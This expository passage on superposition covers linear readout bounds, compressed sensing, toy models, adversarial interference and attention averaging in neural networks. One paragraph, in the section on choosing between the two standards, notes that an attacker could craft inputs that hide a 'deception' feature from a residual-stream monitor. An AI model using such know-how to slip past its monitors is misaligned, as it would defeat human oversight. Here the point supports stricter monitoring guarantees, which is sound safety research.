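The two guarantees differ in whether the set of features or the directions come first. In Vompa's theorem the set comes first, so the directions fail for it only by chance. In the theorem by Garg and colleagues the directions come first and must then work for every set, including one picked to make them fail.

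### Why no arrangement avoids the square

Random directions that serve as their own probes are only one possible design, and a better one might need far fewer dimensions. Shi and colleagues explain that when m is much larger than d, some cosines must be of order 1/√d. A proof that uses each direction as its own probe and relies on small cosines therefore can't cover more than about √d features at once. This limit applies only to that method of proof and doesn't exclude a design with large cosines and well-chosen separate probes.

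Garg and colleagues exclude that too. They prove that any choice of directions and probes needs a dimension of at least order

(k²/log k) log(m/k)

for a fixed ε, which must exceed √5 k^(3/2)/√m. With k = 10 and m = 100,000, that means ε above 0.22. The lower and upper bounds differ by little more than a factor of log k. The proof assumes that d is smaller than this and constructs an input that breaks the guarantee:

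1. Arrange the inner products v_i · u_j in a matrix with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, because each feature has to be readable when it is alone. The matrix has rank at most d, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same d vectors.
2. A theorem by Noga Alon says how small the rank of such a matrix can be. The identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has full rank, and a matrix close to it still needs a high rank. If n features had only off-diagonal entries below ε/k, the rank would have to be at least of order (k²/log k) log n. When d is smaller, any group of n features therefore includes an interfering pair, in which the probe of one overlaps with the direction of the other by at least ε/k.
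3. One interfering pair does no harm by itself, so the proof applies this step to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. Think of the features as points and connect each interfering pair with a line. Every group of this size contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, that is possible only if there are many lines, in this case at least 2km. Since there are m probes, at least one of them interferes with 2k features.
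4. At least k of these 2k overlaps have the same sign. An input made up of those k features, without the probe's own feature, shifts the readout by at least k × ε/k = ε, so the guarantee fails.

Alon's theorem guarantees one bad pair, and Turán's theorem shows that many bad pairs imply an overloaded probe. The random dictionary above also has overloaded probes, and the ten features with the largest cosines correspond to the k features in the last step.

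### What a nonlinear decoder saves

Compressed sensing studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of measurements. Here the list contains the m strengths, and the measurements are the d coordinates of x. Results from the 2000s by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to exactly recover every list with at most k nonzero entries. Like the guarantee by Garg and colleagues, this one covers every combination of features, and it needs fewer dimensions only because its decoder may be nonlinear.

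The decoder in these results is called basis pursuit. Since there are more features than dimensions, many lists of strengths produce the same x, and basis pursuit returns the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This favors lists with few nonzero entries, because spreading a vector over several directions usually takes more total strength than using the right one.

For example, take three feature directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let x be the third one. Their inner products with x are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so a threshold of 1/2 would report all three features as present. Basis pursuit instead chooses the strengths that reproduce x with the smallest total absolute value. The first two directions need strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, a total of 1.4, while the third alone needs a strength of 1. Basis pursuit therefore correctly returns only the third feature.

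The method fails on the same dictionary when two features are present. The sum of the first two directions is (1, 1), with a total strength of 2. But 0.25 times the first direction plus 1.25 times the third also gives (1, 1), with a total strength of only 1.5, so basis pursuit returns the wrong pair. The guarantee therefore needs a condition on the dictionary, usually restricted isometry, which means that any combination of a few directions has almost the length it would have if the directions were orthogonal. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability once d is of order k log(m/k).

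Basis pursuit has to weigh all the features against one another, which a layer cannot do with a single matrix multiplication. Other nonlinear decoders need less computation and work in rounds. Matching pursuit, for example, finds the feature with the largest readout, subtracts its contribution from x and repeats, much like the subtraction that recovered a faint item next to a strong one. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers can do a related type of iterative decoding. So a network might use features over several layers that no single inner product can read, though Vompa regards the connection to what language models actually do as speculative. The lower bound by Garg and colleagues limits reading in one linear step, so it also applies to researchers who look for features with linear probes.

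### Probes that differ from feature directions

Probes chosen separately from the feature directions can read features accurately even if those directions overlap strongly. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, *cat* and *happy*. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. If x contains both features with strength 1, using the directions as probes gives a reading of 1.6 for each. The probes (1, −0.75) for *cat* and (0, 1.25) for *happy* give the correct reading of 1 for each, because the *cat* probe is perpendicular to the *happy* direction and the *happy* probe is perpendicular to the *cat* direction.

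| | *cat* direction (1, 0) | *happy* direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| *cat* probe (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |
| *happy* probe (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 |

These probes are longer than the feature directions, with length 1.25, so they amplify random noise in x by 25%.

The difference between a feature's probe and its direction can be much larger. In Proposition 9 of their paper, Garg and colleagues start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c_1, …, c_m and two more, p and q. They add a multiple of p to every feature direction and the same multiple of q to every probe:

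u_i = c_i + λp  and  v_i = c_i + λq

With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probes. Each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its direction, with a cosine of about 0.1. The readout still works because p and q are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every c_i, so v_i · u_j is close to c_i · c_j. The dimension required by the paper's bound is still of order k² log m, but the constant is up to (1 + λ)⁴ = 256 times as large. Giving p and q two extra dimensions of their own avoids most of this increase, because v_i · u_j then equals c_i · c_j exactly.

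So large cosines between feature directions don't prove that a linear readout will fail. The overlapping token embeddings of the smallest GPT-2 may partly be an example, since they also share a component.

Constructions like this depend on long vectors. For λ = 3, the directions and probes have length √10, or about 3.2. Proposition 11 shows that if no direction or probe is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's direction and its own probe is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this cosine is at least 0.9, but the proposition only limits the cosine between two different features' directions to about 0.55. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers this limit to 0.15. The familiar picture, in which each feature has one direction and different features are orthogonal, is strictly correct only for vectors of length one and an error close to zero.

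Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. They use one set of weights to read a feature and another to write it, and the two can differ. Garg and colleagues explain that neither is the feature's "true" direction, because a feature has both a direction and a probe.

### Why a bias and an activation function do not help in the worst case

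Neural network layers usually add a constant, called the bias, to each inner product and then apply an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A negative bias followed by ReLU removes small interference from the readouts of absent features, so it seems that this should lower the required dimension.

Adding a bias and applying an increasing activation function doesn't help in the worst case, because these steps cannot reverse the order of two readouts. In the random dictionary above, the probe's readout is 0.62 on an input without its item and 0.44 on an input with it. With a bias of −0.5, ReLU turns these into 0.12 and 0, so the input without the item still gets the higher value.

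Garg and colleagues prove a general version for features that are either absent or present with strength 1. Each readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, which can differ between features, and no longer has to give the strength accurately. The dimension d must still be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), for k below √m. The proof is similar to the previous one. Each probe can be scaled so that its readout is 1 when only its own feature is present. An empty input gives a readout of 0, so the threshold must lie between 0 and 1. If d is too small, some probe has k overlaps of the same sign, each slightly larger than 1/k in magnitude. If these overlaps are positive, they can push the readout above 1 when the probe's own feature is absent, and if they are negative, they can pull it below 0 when that feature is present.

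Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analyse a ReLU layer with a bias under both standards. Each direction serves as its own probe, and features are again present or absent. If features occur independently at random and the directions overlap little and evenly, the layer identifies the exact set of present features with high probability when up to order d/log m are present. With random Gaussian directions, the layer identifies every set of k features for k up to order √(d/log m), which is equivalent to d ~ k² log m. With equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions has the same absolute cosine, the limit is of order √d. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because such a frame has at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors, so log m is at most about 2 log d.

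These results cover one layer with an increasing activation function. Garg and colleagues leave decoders with two or more layers as an open question.

### Choosing between the two standards

The stricter standard is the right one when someone may choose the input to cause an error. Suppose a developer monitors a model by testing its residual stream for a feature that indicates deception. A low average error rate gives little protection if an attacker can search for the few combinations that hide the feature, and researchers have crafted such inputs for small trained networks. The stricter standard is also right for a proof that composes readouts, because one unexpected failure would invalidate the steps that follow.

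The stricter standard is too pessimistic for estimating how many features a network can use on ordinary text, because training doesn't measurably penalize a network that fails on one combination in 10²⁰. Shi and colleagues warn that the lower bound doesn't determine average accuracy under a particular distribution of features.

Any real collection of text contains only a tiny share of the possible combinations, so a guarantee for that text can cover fewer cases. Suppose the text contains a trillion combinations, each with ten features. If the directions are random and independent of the text, then by the counting argument about 3,500 dimensions are enough to read all trillion without error, with 99% probability. This compares with 1,300 dimensions for a single combination and 9,300 for every possible combination. At d = 4,096, the limit would be 11 features per combination, compared with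 31 for a single combination and six for every possible combination.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence, since training adjusts the directions to the text. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may therefore have similar directions. Their interference then helps on most inputs, because each feature raises the other's readout when both are present. But in a sentence about Christmas in July, the overlap raises the readout for December even though December is absent.

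## A small trained network that cuts off the interference

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) introduced a very small network that makes it easy to observe how training fits directions to the data, and many later experiments start from it. The network compresses a list of feature strengths into a vector with fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct the list. Each readout is an inner product followed by a bias and a ReLU. As Garg and colleagues proved, the bias and ReLU don't help against the worst combination of features, but they help a great deal on typical sparse inputs.

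### How the network writes and reads

The input is a list a of m strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Write p = 1 − S for the probability that a feature is present. The network has a weight matrix W with d rows and m columns, and column w_i is the direction of feature i. It works in two steps:

x = W a

â = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

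Training adjusts W and the biases b to make the output â as close as possible to a, measured by squared error. Some experiments give more weight to errors on certain features, which are then more "important". Since W both writes and reads, every direction is its own probe. Before the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

‖w_i‖² a_i + Σ_{j ≠ i} (w_i · w_j) a_j + b_i

The directions can have any length, so the network can also make a feature's signal stronger or weaker.

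Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the d most important features and ignoring the others, however sparse they are, because any further feature would add more error through interference than it removes. With the ReLU, the network stores more than d features once the features are sparse enough.

### Two opposed features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. One solution gives the features opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with no bias. The vector x is then a single number, a_1 − a_2, and the two readouts are ReLU(a_1 − a_2) and ReLU(a_2 − a_1).

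| Strengths (a_1, a_2) | x | Readouts before the ReLU | Readouts after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | −0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

If only one feature is present, both readouts are exactly right, unlike the linear readouts that Shi and colleagues considered for the same two directions. If both features are present, they cancel, so the network misses the weaker one and underestimates the stronger one.

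Whether this arrangement reduces the error depends on how often the two features occur together. The alternative is to store feature 1 exactly and always output the average for feature 2, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. The opposed pair makes an error only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Both readouts are then off by the smaller of the two strengths, and the expected error is p²/3. For two equally important features, the opposed pair is better if p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 10%, its error is about a ninth as large.

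### Why the network also needs a bias

The ReLU alone removes negative interference from the readouts of absent features. But with more than two features per dimension, some feature directions must have positive inner products with each other, so an absent feature can have a positive readout.

Five features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors that form a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbors. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, its two neighbors have readouts of 0.31 and the two far features have readouts of −0.81. The ReLU sets the far readouts to zero. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbors to zero too, but it also lowers the readout of feature 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate with longer vectors. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 has a readout of 1 and the other four have readouts of 0.

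The cutoff also makes weaker features harder to read. A feature of strength 0.5 now reads as only 0.28, and one below 0.31 isn't detected. Trained networks therefore remove only part of the positive interference. Elhage and colleagues found that their pentagons had only a slight negative bias.

Features that are either absent or fully present don't have this problem, because there are no weak values to lose. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that Elhage and colleagues' networks tended to fit no more than five features of varying strength into two dimensions, while a later experiment with all-or-nothing features fitted many more. (The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the features in the later experiment also never occurred together.)

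### How sparsity changes the number of stored features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. A feature's direction has length close to one if the network stores the feature and close to zero if it ignores it, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features. When features are almost always present, the network stores 30 of them, one per dimension. It stores more as they become rarer, but the number doesn't rise steadily. It stays at about 60 over a wide range of sparsity, with the features arranged in pairs that point in opposite directions.

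Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Superposition began when features were present less than about 59% of the time (1/p of about 1.7), close to the 4/7 calculated above for a single pair. When p fell below about 25%, the network stored more than two features per dimension.

To find out how much room an individual feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

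D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and each member of an opposed pair has D = 1/2. The trained networks' features clustered at a few values: 3/4 for the corners of a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, which has eight corners in three dimensions. Directions in different groups were orthogonal, so each feature had only a few others that could interfere with it.

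Random directions spread interference over all features instead. Consider 60 features in 30 dimensions, each present 10% of the time with strength 1. With random directions, the noise in a readout is about √(6/30) = 0.45, and a threshold of 1/2 gives about seven false positives and 0.7 misses per input. Using 30 opposed pairs and a ReLU gives no false positives and 0.6 misses. However, random directions can always accommodate another feature, while the 30 pairs leave no room for a 61st.

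Elhage and colleagues suspect that these tidy shapes are at least partly specific to the toy model. In most of these experiments, all features are equally important, equally common and independent of one another, unlike features in text.

### One feature active, or both

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features A and B. Alternating interference occurs when only one of them is present, and the network has to read the other as absent. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present, and the network has to read each at its actual strength.

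The second kind is harder to remove. Suppose that A and B are all-or-nothing features whose unit directions have a cosine of 0.3. The readout of A should be the same whether or not B is present:

| Present | Readout of A | With a bias of −0.3 and a ReLU | Correct pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 0.3 | 0 | low |
| A only | 1 | 0.7 | high |
| A and B | 1.3 | 1 | high |

The bias and ReLU separate the first row from the other two, but the last two rows still differ by 0.3. A ReLU is flat below its threshold and keeps rising above it, so it can merge low values but not high ones. Subtracting a second ReLU that starts at a readout of 1 would bring both high values to 0.7. This requires an extra unit, and it doesn't work if strengths vary, because a readout of 0.8 could come from A at 0.8 or from A at 0.5 together with B at 1.

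Simultaneous interference is also much rarer when features are sparse. If A and B are independent and each is present in 1% of inputs, B occurs without A in 0.99% of inputs and together with A in only 0.01%. Halving the probability p that each feature is present halves the benefit of storing a feature and roughly halves alternating interference, but cuts simultaneous interference to a quarter. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference largely determines whether a network uses superposition.

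Features that exclude each other never interfere at the same time. A token can complete "social security" or "prime factors", but not both. In Pythia, a family of open language models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. They also measured the input weights and biases of all neurons and found that the combination the toy model uses to cut off interference, large weights with large negative biases, was most common in the early layers. That fits the toy model, though weights and biases alone don't prove that a neuron is filtering interference.

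### When interference helps

Features that often occur together cause more simultaneous interference, so one would expect a network to make them orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks did this when there was room. With less room, the networks placed correlated features close together, and with even less, they merged them into a single direction. They tended to give opposite directions to features that rarely occurred together.

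*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tests the same network on real text. It uses the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each input records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gives about 1.6 million training examples with realistic correlations, and the correct answer is known for every word. The networks compress the 10,000 entries into roughly 200 to 1,000 dimensions.

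Interference can help when two features always occur together with the same strength a. If they are stored in one dimension with w_1 = w_2 = 1/√2, then x = √2 a and each readout is exactly a, with half coming from the feature itself and half from the other. The readouts have no error even though the cosine between the directions is 1.

Prieto and colleagues give the general version for networks without a ReLU. If the strengths in the data vary along at most d independent directions, the best network reads every feature exactly. The interference in readout i is then (1 − ‖w_i‖²) a_i, which scales with the signal instead of adding noise. This solution also uses smaller weights. The squared lengths of all its directions add up to d, whereas separate features with filtered interference need a total close to the number of features. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, therefore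 pushes training toward the solution with total d.

Text only roughly meets this condition, and the trained networks combined both methods. For example, they could hardly detect "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but on real passages the readout accounted for more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. Other words improved the readout in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The bias and ReLU kept the readout low on similar passages without the word.

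An example with invented numbers shows how one threshold can produce all three results. Suppose the word itself contributes 0.6 to its readout, its usual context contributes another 0.6, and the bias is −0.6. The readout is then 0 for the word alone, 0 for the context alone, and 0.6 for the two together. The network avoids a false positive when the context appears without the word, but it misses the word in an unusual context.

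The readout of "Christmas" behaves in a similar way. When the word appears alone, its readout is 0.2 instead of the correct 1, and words such as "December" raise it towards 1. If all the months are present, their contributions nearly cancel. The twelve months form a circle in calendar order because neighboring months tend to occur in the same passages. None of them is orthogonal to the others, yet a linear decoder accounts for 98% of the variation in which months are present. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words, the most frequent ones, for which a linear decoder could account for at least half of the variation, a modest standard. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

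These results weaken the assumption that directions are random and independent. In these networks, interference tends to be higher when the tested item is present, so the formula √(k/d), which treats interference as unrelated noise, can overestimate the error on ordinary text. It can underestimate the error on text with unusual combinations of words, because the overlaps are much larger than 1/√d and no longer cancel. The formula still describes a dictionary whose directions are unrelated to the data, but a trained network needs to be tested on inputs without the items that usually appear alongside the tested one.

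Helpful interference also means that part of a high readout is a guess based on other words. Prieto and colleagues found that even poorly recovered words lie close to words with related meanings, so a sensible arrangement doesn't prove that a network has stored each word accurately. Their networks are simple and use the same weights for writing and reading, but they also found similar clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far. The researchers don't have a full theory of when a network will filter interference and when it will use it.

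### Inputs crafted to add up interference

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer. When features are in superposition, one way to construct such a change is to alter many features slightly so that their interference adds up in one readout.

The largest possible effect follows from the geometry. Suppose all directions have length one and an attacker can change the strengths by a list δ of total length β. The readout of feature i, before the bias and ReLU, shifts the most when each δ_j is proportional to the cosine between w_i and w_j. The shift is then

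β √(Σ_j cos²(w_i, w_j)) = β/√D_i

With orthogonal directions, D_i is 1 and the readout moves by at most β. With 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, D_i is about 1/25, so the readout can move by 5β. A β of 0.1 can then move it by 0.5, enough to cross a threshold of 1/2, although the average feature changes by only about 0.0003. This assumes the attacker can set every feature separately, which somebody typing text into a language model can't do.

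Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with input changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Networks with superposition were more than three times as vulnerable as those without, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. We would expect this from the formula, because the square of the shift is proportional to 1/D_i.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism more directly. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input to fewer dimensions than there are classes, then predicts the correct class. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's prediction but not the correct class.

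They searched for attacks by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that increases the error fastest, and compared the results with the best attack calculated from the network's directions. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, and zero for random changes. This agreement is unsurprising in a linear network, because the calculated attack is also the direction in which the gap between the two classes' scores changes fastest.

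Stevinson and colleagues found stronger evidence by varying the amount of compression. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the network less accurate under attack. When they forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to all others, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged. Because they varied the compression themselves, these results show that superposition causes vulnerability in this network.

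Attacks can also carry over to networks the attacker has never seen. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and tested the attacks made for one on the other. The share of attacks that transferred was 5% with independent inputs, 33% with inputs correlated in pairs, and 98% with a correlation pattern that linked all classes in a ring. The stronger correlations led training to nearly the same arrangement of directions each time, so the same changes added up in both networks.

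Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks and whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They first trained 30 toy networks with different sparsity and found that those with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. One exception, which they can't fully explain, was a dip in vulnerability around the point where features form opposed pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used for the attack, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. They then trained networks on equal parts of normal and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were harder to attack and stored fewer features per dimension, which shows that adversarial training reduces superposition in the toy model. In one example they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about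 half as large as in a normally trained network.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested which features adversarial training removes. He made 30 of 100 features strong and 70 weak, and the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels he tested. This evidence is limited because he chose the levels where the effect appears. The strong features were also 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the attack's size depended on the length of the whole input vector. The attack was therefore several times larger than a typical weak feature, which made weak features nearly impossible to protect.

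The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they compared how the scores of uninvolved classes changed with the change expected from the overlaps between class directions. In a classifier with ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. These correlations measure the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed, so they don't show that overlaps make the classifier vulnerable. The narrowest layer also reduced accuracy on normal images from 89% to 59%. The same pattern appeared without a narrow layer when strong weight decay made the network use fewer of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

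Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training and used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure of superposition. The more robust versions had a lower error, as expected if they had less superposition. In another test, a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack raised it only to 128. Both results are consistent with the idea that attacks exploit interference, but adversarial training also changes other properties of a network, any of which could affect the autoencoder's error.

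## Averaging a whole context with uniform attention

Sparse inputs to the toy networks contain only a few features at a time, but an attention head can combine thousands of tokens in one vector. If it weights them all equally, the interference soon exceeds the signal from any single token.

Attention can become nearly uniform even when one token matches the query better than the rest. A head's weights are exponentials of its scores, divided by their sum. Suppose one token scores 5 higher than all the others, which makes its weight e⁵, or about 148, times each of theirs. In a context of 100 tokens it gets 60% of the attention, but among 100,000 tokens it gets only 0.15%. As Bruno, Chen and colleagues explain in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), any fixed lead in score leaves a weight of order 1/n in a context of n tokens. To stay selective, a head needs score differences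 that grow with the length of the context.

### The signal of one token in an average

Suppose that the context contains n different tokens with random directions of length one. Leaving aside the head's own matrices for now, a uniform head returns

x = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n)/n

If we take the inner product of x with the direction of a token in the context, that token contributes a signal of 1/n. Each of the other n − 1 tokens adds a cosine of typical size 1/√d, also divided by n. As in a plain sum, the variances add up, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1/√(nd). The ratio of signal to noise is

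(1/n) / (1/√(nd)) = √(d/n)

A plain sum of k = n items has the same ratio, because dividing by n shrinks the signal and the noise alike.

Normalising the vector's length doesn't help either. The average has a length of about 1/√n, so scaling it to length one multiplies every readout by √n. The signal becomes 1/√n and the noise 1/√d, so their ratio is still √(d/n).

The small size of the average matters when the head adds it to the residual stream, which already contains the current token's embedding with length 1. The embedding's interference is about 1/√d, which is n/√d times as large as the signal. For n = 512 and d = 4,096, that is a factor of eight. Larger weights in the head's output matrix solve this by enlarging the average relative to the embedding, but they can't improve the ratio of signal to interference within the average.

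### A head has fewer dimensions than the residual stream

The value vectors that a head averages have only d_head dimensions. If the matrix that produces them treats all directions alike, they are random directions in the smaller space, with typical cosines of 1/√d_head. The output matrix cannot restore what this first matrix removed. The noise relative to one token's signal is therefore

√(n/d_head)

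rather than √(n/d). The following figures are arithmetic for random directions, not measurements of a trained model. The false-positive rates use a threshold at half of one token's signal.

| Tokens averaged (n) | Noise relative to one token, d_head = 128 | False-positive rate | Noise relative to one token, 4,096 dimensions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.04 | practically 0 |
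| 32 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.09 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 512 | 2 | 40% | 0.35 | 7.9% |
| 4,096 | 5.7 | 46% | 1 | 31% |

With 128 dimensions, even eight tokens are too many to identify reliably from a large vocabulary, because a false-positive rate of 2.3% produces about 730 wrong tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000.

A layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions has 4,096 dimensions in total. To reach the lower noise in the table, all 32 heads would have to average the same context with different value matrices, leaving none for anything else, and the next layer would have to read their outputs together.

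A single head can have less noise if it only has to detect a few chosen tokens. Suppose the rows of its value matrix are the directions of 128 particular tokens. Each coordinate of a value vector is then an inner product in the full d-dimensional space, and the noise for these 128 tokens is √(n/d). The head can read 128 chosen tokens with this noise or keep some information about the whole vocabulary with noise √(n/d_head), but not both.

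### Words that occur more than once

Real contexts repeat words. Let c_t be the number of times token t occurs. If we multiply the readout of token i by n, so that one occurrence counts as 1, we get

c_i + Σ_{t ≠ i} c_t cos(u_i, u_t)

with a noise of √(Σ_{t ≠ i} c_t²/d), as for any sum of items with unequal strengths. Frequent words therefore dominate. Suppose a context of 512 tokens contains *the* 26 times, about 5% of the total, and 486 other tokens once each. The sum of squares is 676 for *the* and 486 for everything else together. At d = 4,096, the noise rises from 0.35 to 0.53.

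If each word keeps its share of the text as the context gets longer, its count and the noise it causes both grow in proportion to n. With 4,096 tokens, *the* would occur about 205 times and by itself cause noise equal to 3.2 occurrences of the tested word.

Most of this noise is predictable. If p_t is the usual share of token t, the expected average is Σ p_t u_t, which is the same for every context length. Its inner product with a given probe is a fixed number, so a bias can subtract it. The remaining noise comes from differences between the actual and expected counts. If tokens occur independently, the count of token t has variance n p_t(1 − p_t), and these variances sum to slightly less than n over the vocabulary. The vector of deviations therefore has length about √n and adds noise of about √(n/d) to one readout. In the example with *the*, this brings the noise back to about 0.35.

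Real text often violates the independence assumption. A rare name that occurs once in a document often occurs again, and nearly every word has a different frequency in a French document than in the average document. A fixed bias doesn't remove the interference caused by these differences.

For an item that makes up a constant share p of the context, averaging works better as the context grows. After the bias has removed the expected part, the signal is np and the noise is about √(n/d), so their ratio is p√(nd). With n = 4,096 tokens and d = 128 dimensions, the ratio is 36 for a word that makes up 5% of the context and 0.18 for a word that occurs once. A uniform head can therefore measure how much of a text is French far more easily than it can tell whether the text mentions a particular person.

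### Counting with a histogram

Counting is a natural test of these limits because the network has to recover how often an item occurs as well as whether it occurs. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024; since heavily revised) studies a task called query count, in which the network has to report how often the last token of a sequence occurs in that sequence. For *a a b b a c c d a*, the answer is 4.

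They prove that one layer with one head can solve this task if d is at least as large as the vocabulary m. Each token gets its own coordinate, and uniform attention turns the context into a histogram, in which coordinate t contains the share of token t. The residual stream still contains the last token, which tells the feed-forward layer which coordinate to read. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, describe a simple way to read it, with one neuron per token. Each neuron adds the token's share to the query's coordinate, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU:

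| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the context | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| After adding the query *a* | 13/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| After subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU | 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 4/9 rather than 4 because attention averages instead of adding. To get the count, the network must multiply by the length of the context, which the average doesn't contain. Yehudai and colleagues illustrate this by repeating a sequence, which doubles the count of every token but leaves the average unchanged. Without information about positions, a transformer layer therefore gives the same output for both sequences. A position embedding that marks the last token solves the problem. So does a special token at the start of the sequence, because uniform attention gives it a weight of 1/(n + 1), which reveals n. Tasks that only require proportions don't have this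 problem.

### The Welch bound and the error of order √n

When m exceeds d, the mean squared cosine over all pairs of tokens has the lower limit given earlier. The largest squared cosine cannot be smaller than the mean, so at least one pair has a cosine of magnitude

√((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

or more. This is the Welch bound. To derive the limit on the mean, arrange all the inner products in a matrix with m rows and m columns. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. Their squares add up to at least m²/d, the value they reach when all d are equal. This sum of squares also equals the sum of all squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) other entries gives the limit.

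Yehudai and colleagues use this bound to prove that if m is at least 2d, some inputs give the histogram solution an error of order √n or more, whatever the embeddings. Their proof has four steps:

1. For m ≥ 2d, the Welch bound guarantees two tokens whose cosine has a magnitude of at least 1/√(2d − 1).
2. Fill half of the context with copies of the first token and half with copies of the second, and ask for the count of the second.
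3. The correct answer is n/2. The copies of the first token shift the readout by at least (n/2)/√(2d − 1).
4. Set n = d. The error is then about √n/(2√2), or 0.35√n.

The last step obscures how the error depends on the dimension d. If d stays fixed, the error in this example grows in proportion to n, not √n, and at a fixed n it shrinks as 1/√d. At d = 4,096, the proof guarantees an error of at most 0.18 for 32 tokens, 2.8 for 512 and 23 for 4,096. Below about 90 tokens, this limit is less than 1/2, so rounding to the nearest whole number would remove the error.

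This result is a worst-case bound, unlike the √(n/d) noise for random contexts, although both involve √n. At n = d = 4,096, the noise is typically about one occurrence, but at least 23 in the worst case. The worst case requires a context filled with the two most similar tokens, and training could make such contexts rare by giving similar directions only to tokens that rarely occur together. A decoder that also reads the first token could subtract its contribution, so the theorem limits the histogram solution, not transformers in general.

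Yehudai and colleagues argue that in transformers of any depth, the weights must grow polynomially with the vocabulary size m once m exceeds d. They reason that two of m embeddings in a limited space must be close together, so the network has to amplify their small difference into a large difference in the count. But the power of m in their bound is only 1/d, and their estimate of the smallest distance is useful only if m exceeds 2^d, which is 65,536 tokens for 16 dimensions. At realistic sizes, the theorem shows that the network must become more sensitive as n grows, since its output has to range from 0 to n, but not that a larger vocabulary requires larger weights.

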